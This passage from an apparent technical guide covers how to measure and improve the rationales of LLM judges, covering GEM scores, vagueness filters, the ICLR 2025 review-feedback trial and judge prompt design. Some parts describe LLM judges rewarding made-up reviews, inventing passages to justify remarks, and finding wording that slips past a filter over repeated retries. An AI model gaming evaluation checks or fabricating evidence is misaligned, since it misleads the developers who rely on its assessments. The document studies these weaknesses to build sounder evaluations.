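Here p(a | i) is the probability that the judge writes a after reading i, and p(a) is the average of p(a | i) over all items. The score is the quantity Jiwei Li and colleagues used to discourage dull replies, with λ set to 1. It is measured in bits, so a score of 1 means the item makes the assessment twice as probable, and a score of 10 means about a thousand times as probable. Singling out one of ten items takes only log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, so an assessment can be matched to its item with very little information.

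A language model can estimate both terms. It assigns each token in the assessment a probability given the tokens before it, first with the item in the prompt and then without. Adding up the base-2 logarithms from each pass gives log₂ p(a | i) and an approximation of log₂ p(a). For boilerplate like "could be more detailed", the two sums are nearly equal, so the score is near zero. A phrase taken from the item, such as "did not differ between groups", is much less probable without the item in the prompt, so it scores much higher.

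Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*, developed a related estimator called GEM. It measures how much a review reveals about another reviewer's review of the same paper, and not how much it reveals about the paper. The idea comes from research on how to pay people for honest reports that nobody can verify, where one solution is to pay them according to how well their report predicts someone else's. For a candidate review x and a reference review y, the score is

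GEM(x, y) = log p(ŷ | x̂) − log p(ŷ)

The hats mark versions of the two reviews that GPT-4o has summarised and rephrased, so that a shared writing style doesn't raise the score. Llama 3.1 8B supplies the probabilities. A variant called GEM-S also conditions both terms on the paper's abstract, so points predictable from the abstract add little to a review's score.

The reference review doesn't have to be correct or complete. If the two reviewers work independently, their reviews can share information only through the paper, so on average a review can't contain more information about the other review than about the paper. Xu and colleagues also prove that if one reviewer's output is a noisier version of another's, the noisier one can't outscore the other by more than ε on a large enough set of papers, where ε bounds the error in the language model's probabilities. Nobody knows how large that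 error is in practice.

GEM was tested on human reviews of 300 ICLR papers by altering the reviews and measuring how far the average score moved, in standard deviations. GPT-4o, used as an ordinary LLM judge of review quality, was tested the same way.

| Change to the review | GPT-4o as judge | GEM | GEM-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting every other sentence | −1.29 | −0.40 | −0.41 |
| Having GPT-4o fill the gaps after deletion | −0.42 | −0.31 | −0.21 |
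| Substituting a review based only on the abstract | +0.72 | −0.19 | −0.57 |
| Rephrasing by GPT-4o | +0.19 | −0.06 | −0.05 |
| Rephrasing by Llama 3.1 | +0.10 | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Adding meaningless sentences | +0.11 | −0.06 | −0.07 |

The GPT-4o judge gave higher scores to reviews that Claude 3 Sonnet had made up from a paper's abstract than to the human reviews they replaced. GEM and GEM-S gave the made-up reviews lower scores than the human ones, and rephrasing or padding a review did not raise either score.

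But GPT-4o's scores changed more when sentences were missing. They also agreed slightly better with an instructor's grades for about 180 student reviews of project proposals, with a rank correlation of 0.54, compared with 0.48 for GEM-S and 0.43 for GEM. Without the rephrasing step, GEM's correlation dropped to 0.30, so shared style can distort the score considerably. GEM's advantage is that it was more resistant to these particular tricks, and a newer judge than GPT-4o might resist them too.

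Another weakness of GEM is that a model can score well by repeating what a paper says about itself. When Xu and colleagues scored reviews by various models, several large models beat the human average on GEM and GEM-S. When the researchers also gave the estimator a summary of the strengths and weaknesses that the papers' authors had stated, human reviewers scored highest. They attribute this to models picking up the limitations that authors admit to, while people often leave these out to save effort. A judge that copies details from its item would benefit in the same way.

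GEM also needs reference reviews with some original human content. If GPT-4o wrote all the references, it might unfairly score highest as a candidate. This limits GEM's use where LLM judges have replaced human reviewers, although a modest set of human assessments may be enough to compare a few judges.

### Measuring the four assessments of the drug-trial summary

The four assessments of the drug-trial summary show what these measures miss. The ActReview scores in the table below come from applying the formula to the rationales alone. All the other numbers are invented for illustration. In the hypothetical swap test, a model decides whether the rationale could plausibly have been about each of ten summaries of other trials. The GEM-style score uses a hypothetical expert's assessment as its reference: "The summary wrongly claims fewer hospital admissions".

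| Assessment | ActReview score | Other summaries it fits | log₂ p(a \| i) | log₂ p(a) | Bits about the item | Bits about the expert's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: could be more detailed | 0 | 8 of 10 | −34 | −35 | 1 | 0 |
| B: "halved" has no basis | 0 | 1 of 10 | −48 | −62 | 14 | 9 |
| C: "240 patients" matches | 0.3 | 0 of 10 | −38 | −60 | 22 | 1 |
| D: admissions "did not differ" | 0 | 1 of 10 | −62 | −100 | 38 | 12 |

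ActReview's formula ranks C first because "240" is the only number in any of the rationales. It gives D a zero, the same score as A. The swap test and the bits about the item both identify A as generic, but B and C pass both measures, as D does.

B passes because it is about hospital admissions, which the summary mentions. The invented word "halved" makes B less probable, but the rest of the sentence raises its probability by more. C passes because it repeats five words from the summary, and words already in the prompt are easy to predict. D has more bits than C mainly because it is longer. Per word, C has 2.8 bits and D has 2.2, so correcting for length would rank C, the irrelevant rationale, above D, the sound one.

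Comparison with the expert's assessment works better on C, since the number of patients doesn't suggest that an expert would object to the claim about admissions. It helps much less with B, which identifies the right part of the summary and only misquotes it. Catching B requires searching the summary for the quotation, while catching C requires checking whether the score follows from the evidence, for example with an entailment check, which tests whether one text follows from another.

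A well-chosen swap can also show the problem with C. Suppose the other item is a corrected copy of the same summary, without the words "and cut hospital admissions". C fits the corrected copy as well as it fits the original, so it can't justify marking down the original or excusing its mistake. D doesn't fit the corrected copy, because it is about the words that were removed. But an evaluator can make the corrected copy only if they already know what is wrong with the summary, so this swap works best on test sets with planted errors.

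### Good assessments that look generic

These measures can also flag a correct assessment. Suppose the judge receives the corrected summary, writes "Every figure matches the source", and scores it 5/5. This is correct, and there may be little else worth adding. But the assessment includes no numbers or references to a particular passage, would fit any other accurate summary, and is only slightly more probable given the item than without it.

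A score from 1 to 5 without a rationale can carry at most log₂ 5 (about 2.3) bits about the item on average, and a yes-or-no answer can carry at most 1 bit. A perfect judge with an atomic rubric would therefore look more generic than a poor judge that fills a paragraph with irrelevant quotations. A better comparison would use the rationales of judges that had the same instructions and a similar amount of space, or the total information in all of a judge's yes-or-no answers about an item.

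Faults that many items share cause a similar error. Suppose that a summariser wrongly reports an effect on hospital admissions in a share q of its summaries. The judge catches the mistake every time, always describes it in the same sentence and never uses that sentence otherwise. If the probability of the sentence is c for a faulty summary, it is qc for a summary picked at random, so the information in the sentence is

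log₂ c − log₂ qc = log₂(1/q)

The sentence scores 6.6 bits if one summary in a hundred has the fault, but only 1 bit, the same as the vague assessment A in the table, if half of them do. It is equally true in both cases, and the developer probably needs it more in the second, because a fault that common is the one to fix first.

A swap test penalises the same sentence, since it fits half of the other items. This may have affected the ICLR results. Liang and colleagues found that GPT-4's criticisms overlapped with a human reviewer's by 47% on rejected papers and by 31% on the papers the conference had ranked highest. Two human reviewers overlapped by 44% and 24%. Liang and colleagues suggest that rejected papers have more obvious flaws, which any reviewer will notice. If some of those flaws are common ones, such as a missing comparison with earlier methods, then part of the 3.91% overlap that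 remained after the shuffle may come from criticisms that were true of both papers.

An evaluator can avoid this error by swapping assessments only into items that don't have the fault. But someone must first establish which items have it, and that person could then check the judge's claims directly.

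## Filters that flag vague assessments and return them for revision

A developer can use a second judge model to assess the first judge's rationale instead of counting references or swapping items. The second judge receives the item, the verdict, the rationale and a list of criteria, and classifies the rationale as substantive or not. It can detect a stock complaint in new wording, which a phrase count would miss. But it also makes mistakes, and the developer still has to decide what to do with an assessment that fails.

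### Yes-or-no criteria

Li and colleagues wrote two prompts for a second judge. One is for test items where the researchers planted an error in the worse answer. The prompt identifies the wrong answer and the type of error it contains, and the second judge answers yes only if the rationale points out that error. It answers no if the rationale merely states that "Answer A is better" or names some other fault.

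The other prompt is for ordinary items, where nobody has labelled the error. A rationale passes if it identifies a specific, substantive fault in the losing answer, or a specific strength of the winner that the loser lacks. It fails if it makes only generic statements or cites only surface properties such as conciseness, formatting or a confident tone. o3-mini's praise for an emoji and a heading would probably fail.

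In the drug-trial example, assessment A ("could be more detailed") would fail under either prompt. Assessment C correctly quotes the number of patients but would fail the planted-error prompt because it never mentions hospital admissions. It might still pass the ordinary prompt because the number of patients is specific and substantive. Without a labelled error, a second judge has to infer what the rationale should have mentioned.

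Li and colleagues applied the planted-error prompt to 700 rationales for correct verdicts, 100 from each of seven judges, and 78 (11%) failed. The failures include both generic rationales and ones that named the wrong error, so fewer than 11% were vague. Most of the items were easy.

On harder items, they also estimated how often a judge was both correct and able to support its verdict. When GPT-4o-mini was correct, 75% of its rationales passed, but it was correct on only about 27% of the items, so it did both on 20%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did both on 77%. These estimates are based on very small samples of rationales.

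One human annotator then reviewed all 78 failures and 42 of the passes, and agreed with 68 of the failures and all 42 passes. If the other passes were also correct, the second judge wrongly rejected 10 of 632 good rationales, or 1.6%. Six of those ten were about answers that left out an essential condition, where it is harder to tell whether a rationale has identified the problem.

These results are probably too favourable. The annotator could see the second judge's labels, which encourages agreement. Finding no errors in 42 passed rationales is also compatible with an error rate of up to about 7%, or around 40 more bad rationales among the 622 that passed. Li and colleagues also checked only the planted-error prompt against human labels, not the ordinary prompt that a developer would normally need.

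### Labels for particular faults

A yes-or-no flag doesn't show the judge what to fix. *Reviewing the Reviewer* (Purkayastha, Wan and colleagues, 2026) sorts problems in peer reviews under 25 labels from the guidelines of ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions to computational linguistics conferences. Seven labels are for remarks that are not specific enough, such as "X is not clear" without a reason. The other 18 are for "lazy thinking", or easy grounds for dismissing a paper, such as the complaint that its authors could have run one more experiment.

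A filter that checks only for vagueness would miss some lazy thinking, because a lazy objection can be specific. In one example, a reviewer objected that a paper had tested only the Gemma model, although the paper's abstract listed five models, including GPT-4 Omni and Llama 3.1.

Four doctoral students labelled 1,309 sentences from 100 reviews. When more than one student labelled the same review, their agreement on the issues was only 0.53, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. A program trained on these labels therefore learns from somewhat inconsistent judgments.

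The program that worked best divides the task between a language model and a conventional classifier:

1. For each type of issue, the language model compares labelled examples and writes ten yes-or-no questions.
2. It answers every question for a new passage. The program records yes as 1, no as −1 and "not relevant" as 0.
3. A classifier made of many decision trees predicts the labels from those numbers.

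Purkayastha and colleagues scored the program on F0.5, which combines precision (the share of flags that are right) and recall (the share of real issues flagged) but gives precision more weight. The program scored 0.51, compared with 0.39 for RoBERTa, a small language model trained on the same data, and 0.23 for the best language model that assigned labels directly, without training examples. Tuning the program to avoid false alarms gave it a precision of 0.90 but a recall of only 0.24. Tuning it to catch more issues raised recall to 0.67 and lowered precision to 0.42.

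They also tested whether the flags help people rewrite reviews. Two doctoral students rewrote 50 reviews using only the labels for the detected issues, and two others also received written feedback on each issue. Senior students judged the rewrites more constructive than the originals in 85% of comparisons when the rewriters had only the labels, and in 95% when they also had feedback.

The written feedback seems to have helped, since rewrites made with it also beat the label-only ones in 85% of comparisons. But a different pair of writers produced each set, so some of the difference may come from the writers. The number of identified issues fell by 85% with labels alone and by 92% with feedback, which suggests that naming the problem was enough for most of the improvement.

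A teacher's feedback to students can also be a stock phrase that would suit any essay. Learning Commons, which publishes evaluation tools for developers of educational software, has an evaluator called Student Response Specificity. It checks whether feedback refers to the student's own idea, wording or evidence, and whether it reflects an accurate understanding of what the student wrote. It marks feedback down for discussing something the student never attempted. Assessment B isn't generic, but it should fail a check like this because its word "halved" is invented.

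The evaluators in this set follow a coaching rubric that Learning Commons says was developed by two educational organisations, Quill.org and Leanlab Education. Learning Commons validated them only for grades 8 and 9, on short answers in which students complete a claim with "because" and a piece of evidence. It also warns that scores can vary between runs, especially in borderline cases. Before using one of them on LLM judges, a developer would need to measure how closely it agrees with human raters about the judges' rationales.

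### How many flags are right

Suppose a judge produces 1,000 assessments, 200 of them generic, and a filter flags 90% of the generic ones and wrongly flags 10% of the others. It flags 180 generic assessments and 80 good ones, 260 in all, so only 69% of its flags are correct.

In general, if π is the share of assessments that are generic, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are right is

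dπ / (dπ + f(1 − π))

A smaller share of a filter's flags are correct when the judge improves, because fewer of the assessments are generic. Suppose a filter catches 90% of generic assessments and wrongly flags 10% of good ones. If only 50 of 1,000 assessments are generic, it flags 45 of them and 95 good ones, so 68% of its flags are wrong. A developer who keeps the filter after switching to a better judge might then do more harm than good by returning every flagged assessment for revision.

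The table compares the hypothetical filter with the two settings that Purkayastha and colleagues reported, assuming that 200 of 1,000 assessments are generic. It is only an illustration, because their precision and recall were measured for issue labels in human reviews and would change with the share of faulty passages.

| Filter | Generic, flagged | Good, flagged | Share of flags that are right | Generic among those that pass |
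|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% detection, 10% false alarms | 180 | 80 | 69% | 20 of 740 |
| Strict setting | 48 | 5 | 90% | 152 of 947 |
| Loose setting | 134 | 185 | 42% | 66 of 681 |

The strict setting suits a system that interrupts busy people, who will ignore it if it is often wrong. It is a poor choice for cleaning a dataset because it only reduces the share of generic assessments from 20% to 16%.

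### The ICLR 2025 study

The largest test of returning vague comments for revision took place at ICLR 2025. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* describes a system that commented on reviews of papers submitted to the conference. People wrote the reviews, although some may have had help from a language model. The system commented on vague or unjustified criticism, questions that the submission had already answered, and unprofessional remarks. Most of its comments were about vagueness.

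A review comment counted as specific enough if it identified where the problem was, stated it clearly, explained why it mattered and gave concrete examples. The prompt also told the models not to nitpick. For instance, the models were supposed to query a remark that the novelty was "limited considering the ICLR standards", but not one that doubted the novelty because the algorithm seemed to combine two named techniques.

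The system made five calls to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Two "actors" separately read the paper and the review (without its scores) and drafted feedback. An "aggregator" merged the two drafts. A "critic" corrected errors, checked that any quotation appeared word for word in the paper and removed trivial points. A "formatter" then paired each problematic comment with its feedback. The process took about a minute and cost around 50 cents per review.

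Feedback had to pass four reliability tests, which also used language models, before the system posted it. It failed if it only praised the reviewer, addressed the paper's authors instead of the reviewer, merely restated the reviewer's comment, or had the wrong format. If the feedback failed, the system ran the whole pipeline again, and it posted nothing if the second attempt also failed.

The researchers randomly divided the papers into three equal groups, in which none, half or all of the reviews would be eligible for feedback. This put 22,467 reviews in the feedback group and 22,364 in the control group. The system posted feedback on 18,946 reviews. It found nothing to improve in 2,692 others and withheld feedback from 829 because of failed tests. The paper describes these exceptions as less than 8% of the selected reviews, but 3,521 of 22,467 is almost 16%. (They are 8% of all the reviews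 in the study.)

Reviewers were free to ignore the feedback. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues had announced in *Assisting ICLR 2025 reviewers with feedback* that only the reviewer and the program chairs would see it and that it would play no part in decisions. Of the reviewers who received feedback, 27% revised their reviews, compared with 9% of the control group. This comparison slightly exaggerates the effect because it leaves out reviews in the feedback group that needed no feedback. But even if only the recipients in that group revised, the rate for the whole group would be 22%, so the feedback clearly prompted many revisions.

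The recipients who revised adopted an estimated 12,222 suggestions, about two thirds of the suggestions they received but only 17.5% of the 69,836 that the system made. The estimate is based on labels from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which agreed with human labels on 92% of a test set of 222 suggestions.

Reviewers who adopted a suggestion did very different amounts of work. One had written that three theorems relied on a strong assumption. After the system asked why this was a problem, the reviewer cited two earlier works that went beyond the assumption and pointed to an appendix in one of them. Another reviewer had complained that a paper covered only image classification. The system suggested asking how the method might be adapted to other visual tasks and what challenges would arise, and the reviewer pasted both questions into the review. The second revision adds almost nothing about the paper,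 although the study presents it as an example of a suggestion that made a review more actionable.

Two AI researchers compared the original and revised versions of 100 reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. Each review had received three or four pieces of feedback, and its writer had adopted more than 60% of them. In *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality*, Zou and Thakkar say the feedback improved quality in 89% of cases, which is too broad because 73% of recipients made no substantive changes. The comparison also left out reviews that people in the control group had revised on their own initiative.

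Length may also have influenced the preferences. Recipients who revised added 80 words on average, and people may mistake a longer review for a better one. *Peer reviews of peer reviews* (Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2025) tested for this bias in a randomized trial by padding reviews with uninformative text. The ICLR researchers cite that work as showing that people are highly susceptible to the bias.

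The feedback had little effect on scores and changed reviewers' reasons more than their verdicts. During the review period, 8.1% of reviewers with feedback changed at least one score, compared with 7.5% of the control group, and the average changes did not differ significantly. Papers with at least one review in the feedback group had an acceptance rate of 32.3%, compared with 30.8% for papers with none, which was also not a significant difference. Authors wrote 6% longer replies to reviews in the feedback group, perhaps because they had more to answer.

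The preprint gives no error rates for the reliability tests. The researchers wrote at most five cases for each test and adjusted its prompt until it got all of them right, so those cases can't show how often it would be wrong on new feedback. They also refined the pipeline until its feedback on 50 poor reviews passed every test. The tests blocked the feedback for 829 reviews, but some of it may have been good, and some of the feedback that passed may have been bad. None of the four tests checked whether the feedback was true. The pipeline used the critic for that, and the preprint gives no error rate for the critic either.

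The method may also not work on LLM judges. A person who writes that a paper is hard to follow often has a particular passage in mind and can name it when asked. An LLM judge may not have based the same remark on any particular passage, and may invent one when asked. Human reviewers could also leave their comments unchanged, and most did, whereas a model told to revise will usually do so even when it has nothing to add.

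### What to do with a flagged assessment

A developer can have the judge rewrite the flagged assessment, discard it, give it less weight, record that there is no verdict, or send the item to a person. The ICLR study tested only rewriting, done by people rather than LLM judges, so the choice between these options depends mostly on what the verdicts are for.

Rewriting can produce a useful rationale and keeps every item in the evaluation, but the developer should let the judge change its verdict as well as its rationale. If the judge behind assessment A has to find a more specific reason for its 4 out of 5, it may quote the number of patients, as in C. If it reassesses the summary from the beginning, it may notice the false claim about hospital admissions.

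Discarding vague assessments takes little effort, and it was sensible for the ICLR system's own feedback because a reviewer who received none lost little. Discarding an LLM judge's assessments can distort an evaluation, because vague rationales may be more common for some kinds of error. In Li and colleagues' human check, 42 of the 120 rationales concerned omissions and 17 concerned fabricated facts. The passes in that sample were spread fairly evenly across error types, so most of the difference must come from failures. If a summariser often leaves out essential conditions, discarding flagged assessments could remove many of the items that show this and make the summariser look better than it is.

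A developer can avoid this loss by keeping flagged verdicts and lowering their confidence to match the judge's accuracy on flagged items with known answers. Suppose the judge is right 90% of the time when its rationale passes the filter and 70% of the time when it fails. A flagged verdict could then be given a confidence of 0.7. If the two rates are equal, the flag doesn't help predict whether the verdict is right, and lowering the confidence would be a mistake.

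Li and colleagues' results can't show whether the rates differ, because their second judge assessed only rationales for correct verdicts. They found that more accurate judges tended to write better rationales, with a correlation of 0.75 across seven judges, but this doesn't show that any one judge is less accurate when its rationale is vague.

If the system abstains, it reports that it has no verdict. Unlike a silent discard, this leaves a visible gap, and a training program can skip the item instead of rewarding a guess. With the filter from the worked example, the system would abstain on 260 of 1,000 items, 80 of them because of false alarms. That may be acceptable when a developer has plenty of training examples, but less so when someone needs a verdict on every item.

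Sending flagged assessments to a person is the safest response if the person has time and checks the item being judged as well as the rationale. Learning Commons recommends keeping a human in the loop and treating its evaluators' outputs as directional signals. In the worked example, the person would read 260 assessments instead of 1,000. They should also read a random sample of the 740 that passed to estimate how many generic ones the filter misses.

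### Retrying until something passes

Rewriting becomes riskier when the system repeats it until the filter is satisfied. Suppose that a bad assessment passes with probability 0.2. If the judge makes four independent attempts and all of them are bad, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.8⁴ = 0.59

So a filter that stops 80% of bad assessments on a single attempt stops only 41% of these cases over four attempts. The better filter from the worked example lets a bad assessment through 10% of the time on one attempt and 34% of the time over four. If the judge never improved its 200 generic assessments, about 69 would eventually pass, compared with 20 without retries.

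Real attempts are not independent. A judge may repeat the same vague remark and be rejected every time, in which case retries add less risk. In the extreme case where 20% of bad assessments always pass and the rest never do, four attempts let through no more than one would. But if the judge is told why each attempt failed, it may find wording that passes, and the risk can then exceed the 59% expected from four independent attempts. A second judge swayed by the mere presence of citations would make such wording easier to find.

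Retries are worthwhile if the judge can actually repair its rationale. Let g be the chance that an attempt is good, and suppose that good attempts pass 90% of the time and bad ones 20%. If the attempts are independent, the share of bad assessments among those that pass is

0.2(1 − g) / (0.2(1 − g) + 0.9g)

The share of passing assessments that are bad is 18% when g is 0.5 and 67% when g is 0.1. This share doesn't depend on the number of attempts, so extra retries let more assessments through without improving their quality. For items that the judge can't interpret correctly, g is close to zero and almost every assessment that passes is bad.

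The ICLR system limited this risk by allowing only two attempts. A developer who allows more should measure the filter's accuracy on the assessments that finally pass, because its accuracy on first drafts will be misleadingly high. They should also record the number of attempts, since an assessment that passed on the fourth try is more suspect than one that passed on the first.

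## Judge prompts that require evidence before a score

A filter can only be applied after the judge has written an assessment, but a developer can also write the judge's prompt to require evidence before a score. Such prompts combine many design choices, and there is hardly any evidence that some of the most popular choices have an effect.

### What the judge is shown

Kumar and colleagues showed that judges need the source, and they also found evidence that the wrong source can do harm. When they gave a judge a document from another item, it found 76% of the marked errors, compared with 61% without any document. But it also raised 20.9 false alarms per error-free answer, up from 12.4. With the correct source, it found 92% of the errors and raised only 7.5 false alarms. The wrong document apparently made the judge flag more errors overall, and some of the extra flags happened to be real errors.

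The judge may not need the whole source. Given only the most relevant 11% of it, the judge achieved 98% of the recall it had with the full source. Mixing the source with up to ten irrelevant documents lowered recall by 2 to 5 percentage points. A developer with long documents can therefore select passages for the judge, as long as the selection includes the relevant sentence.

Kumar and colleagues also varied the rest of the prompt, using 166 answers. Including the source accounted for the entire 32-percentage-point rise in recall, while including a list of requirements reduced false alarms the most, by 3.59 per error-free answer. They did this analysis after their original prediction failed, so it needs confirmation. Including the user's question improved neither measure. On another dataset, a judge without the source flagged 54% of correct answers when given the question and 20% when given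 only the answer. Perhaps the question led the judge to generate its own answer and reject anything different.

However, material can help a judge even if the rubric never mentions it. In *Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?* (2026), the rubric didn't mention the transcript, but removing the transcript from a judge's input lowered its agreement with human grading from 94% to 90%, a difference of about four of the 93 answers tested. In *RPC-Bench* (2026), which tests how well models understand research papers, a judge similarly benefited from seeing the paper's title and abstract.

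Changing the format of the source also helps a little and takes little effort. When Kumar and colleagues numbered the source's sentences and required a citation for each complaint, false alarms fell from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer.

### Narrow criteria and checklists

A developer can ask a judge one broad question, such as how good an essay is, or several narrow ones. In their survey of rubrics, Chen and colleagues describe evidence that checklists consistently outperform reward models that give a single score. Checklists seem to help prompted judges less reliably.

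Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, compared several kinds of prompt using four datasets and four judges, which makes 16 combinations. Scoring each trait separately (an essay's organisation, for example) agreed better with human scores than one overall score did in 11 of the 16. A checklist did better than the overall score in nine, but on essays by learners of English it did worse with all four judges. (On one dataset, the trait method's results for two different judges are identical to four decimal places, so one of them may be an error.)

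Checklists look better in *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026), where DeepSeek-V3 picked the better of two responses. Its agreement with experts was measured with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. For summaries, kappa rose from 0.61 to 0.68 when the judge saw a checklist but still gave a single verdict. For content generation, it rose from 0.49 to 0.79 when the judge marked every criterion and then gave an overall verdict. The overall verdict lets the judge give a serious fault more weight than several trivial successes.

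Answering all the criteria in one call is cheaper than making one call per criterion, but it can be much less accurate. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark, RuVerBench, to test this and other choices. It contains 2,458 yes-or-no criteria, each with a long output and a human label. Some outputs are research reports, which average 7,100 tokens. The others are logs of coding agents (models that edit software and run tools), which average 49,400 tokens. The best judge's balanced accuracy was 94.7% on the reports and 89.4% on the logs.

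Peng and colleagues tested batching, which puts several criteria in one call, with six judges on a fifth of the benchmark. On the reports, batching caused small changes in both directions. On the logs, every judge got worse once a call contained four or five criteria, often by ten points or more. They attribute the drop to the number of decisions the judge has to make about the same long log, where the evidence for even one criterion may be spread across many tool calls and edits.

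Small differences in this test mean little. Only 145 of the 843 criteria for coding logs are labeled "not satisfied", so a fifth of the criteria would include about 29 with that label, or roughly seven in each of the benchmark's four categories. If a judge changes its answer on one of those 29, its score moves by nearly two points. But noise probably doesn't explain large losses in all six judges.

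Separate calls may also stop one mistake from affecting other scores. The judge in *RPC-Bench* did better when it scored each dimension independently, because an odd score on one could affect the others when it scored them together.

### Described score levels

A rubric can describe what earns a 2, a 3 or a 4 instead of only naming the ends of the scale. These descriptions give the judge something to compare the text with, but researchers have mostly tested other properties of scales. *JudgeSense* (2026) measured how often 25 judges gave the same verdict when the same request was worded differently. Rewording lowered agreement by 0.181 on the task with ordered scores and by at most 0.057 on the other three tasks, which is a good reason to settle a scale's wording before using it.

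Replacing the scale with a yes-or-no question doesn't necessarily help. In *RECITE* (2026), GPT-4o judged revised eligibility criteria, and its agreement with experts was 0.694 when it scored them from 0 to 4 but only 0.292 when it made a yes-or-no decision. The comparison is biased towards the scale, because only the scale's agreement figure includes partial credit for near misses. *RPC-Bench* found that scores with decimals matched human assessments better than whole-number scores, which bunched together.

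Clearer descriptions can also make judges agree on the wrong standard. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 clarified the guidelines of three datasets without seeing human labels. Five judges then agreed more with each other, but no more with people. Developers should therefore test new level descriptions against human scores, not just a second judge.

### Passages marked by experts

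Another option is to show the judge which parts of the correct answer matter. *GREEKBARBENCH* (Chlapanis, Galanis and colleagues, 2025) tested this on questions from the Greek bar exams. The simple prompt included the facts, the question and the correct answer, and asked for an explanation before each of three scores. For the other prompt, legal experts marked the passages of the correct answer relevant to each score and, within them, the few words that an answer had to get right. The judge checked whether the answer being graded covered those passages, then scored it.

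Two lawyers had graded answers from five models on 87 questions. The measure of agreement concerns how a judge ranks these models, not how it grades each answer. For every pair of models, it compares how confident the experts and the judge are that one is better than the other:

agreement = average over pairs of (1 − |p_experts − p_judge|)

Each p comes from a significance test of the difference between the two models' scores. If p is 0.02 for the experts and 0.30 for the judge, the pair contributes 0.72.

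| Judge | Simple prompt | Marked passages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.723 | 0.856 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.807 | 0.855 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.751 | 0.794 |
| Llama-Krikri-8B | 0.747 | 0.751 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.695 | 0.708 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.819 | 0.749 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.542 | 0.372 |

The marked passages raised GPT-4.1-mini to about the level of agreement between the two lawyers (0.85). But Gemma, the best judge with the simple prompt, got worse, as did GPT-4.1-nano. Five models make only ten pairs, so a few pairs can change the result considerably, and all of these judges are fairly old. Still, a developer can't assume that more detailed guidance helps every judge, and experts have to spend time marking passages for each new question.

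### Evidence first, boundary reasons and "insufficient evidence"

A language model writes from left to right, so a quotation can influence a judge's score only if it comes first. Otherwise, the judge can only use it to defend the score it already gave. The prompts in RuVerBench use both orders. For coding logs, the judge writes its reasoning before the result, and for reports it writes yes or no before a brief justification. Peng and colleagues didn't compare the two orders on the same task. The order probably matters less for judges that reason privately before they answer, as 17 of their 18 judges did.

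Asking a judge for reasoning doesn't guarantee better verdicts. In *Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?*, step-by-step reasoning didn't improve agreement with human grading, took about ten times as long and left nearly a fifth of the responses without a readable verdict. Quoting evidence is different from free reasoning, but even a quotation written before the verdict may not affect it.

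Some prompts also require the judge to explain why the score is not one level higher or lower. In principle this forces the judge to compare neighbouring levels. Hong and colleagues include this requirement in their prompt but never tested its effect separately. The reasons in their published example are rather generic. For instance, "The essay uses source-based evidence, but some explanation remains general" would fit a great many student essays. None of the four reasons includes a quotation from the essay. A developer who wants specific reasons should probably have the judge cite the passage that rules out each neighbouring score.

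A prompt can also allow the judge to answer "insufficient evidence". Peng and colleagues removed about 6% of their original criteria as ambiguous or unverifiable, such as a demand for the "most up-to-date" information with no reference date. The judges could answer only yes or no, so RuVerBench can't show whether a third answer would help. In ordinary use, a judge will be given such criteria and have to guess unless the prompt allows a third answer.

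The third answer needs a narrow definition, or a judge could use it to avoid difficult decisions. Under RuVerBench's instructions, human annotators marked a criterion as not satisfied if the output contained no evidence of meeting it. They flagged an item only when the criterion was ambiguous or the material didn't allow a reliable decision.

How much evidence a judge should require for a yes depends on the judge. Peng and colleagues tried a strict prompt that allowed a yes only if the output explicitly and completely satisfied the criterion. On the coding logs, it raised Qwen3.5-27B's score by 11.8 points and lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. They also examined the errors of several leading judges and found that some accepted partial evidence, while others added requirements that weren't in the rubric. A strict prompt should reduce the first kind of error but may encourage the second.

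### How RULERS scores a text

RULERS, the system that Hong and colleagues built, combines most of these choices. It works in three steps:

1. A language model converts the rubric into traits, 20 checklist items, score descriptions and rules for evidence. A program stores the result with a hash, a digital fingerprint that reveals later changes, and uses the same version for every text.
2. A program divides the text into numbered sentences and paragraphs. The judge marks each checklist item 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present) and cites evidence. The program then checks that each quotation occurs in the sentence or paragraph cited.
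3. The program calculates a score for each trait and calibrates the result with 200 texts that people have scored.

Fixing the rubric once prevents the judge from interpreting it differently for each text, but the fixed version may be somewhat arbitrary. When Hong and colleagues repeated the conversion three times for a rubric on summaries, the number of items that required a short quotation averaged 11.7 out of 20, with a standard deviation of 7.2. If the original rubric is vague, the fixed version can be vague too.

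Every checklist item has one of four evidence types. The examples come from a student essay:

| Type of criterion | Evidence required | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A local feature | A quotation from one numbered sentence | States a clear position |
| Development or organisation | A passage from a paragraph, with a supporting quotation | Orders reasons coherently |
| A quality of the whole text | A short diagnosis with representative passages | Keeps an overall focus |
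| Something no short quotation can justify | Lower confidence or a flag for human review | Is readable enough for the task |

The last type is sensible because a judge that has to quote evidence for a readability score will find a sentence whether or not it proves anything. Omissions are also difficult. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) finds that judges of AI-written clinical notes are better at verifying what a note contains than at noticing what it lacks. A judge can't quote a missing fact from the note. It could quote the source sentence that the note left out, but RULERS checks quotations only against the text being scored.

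For each trait, the program divides the sum of the decisions d by the highest possible sum:

μ = Σd / (2n)

Here n is the number of checklist items for the trait. If the decisions are 2, 1, 2, 0 and 1, μ is 6/10, or 0.6. The program then maps μ onto the trait's scale and rounds the result. On a scale from 1 to 6, this gives

1 + 0.6 × (6 − 1) = 4

Every item counts equally, so 2, 2, 2, 0 and 0 would also give a 4, whichever two criteria the text failed.

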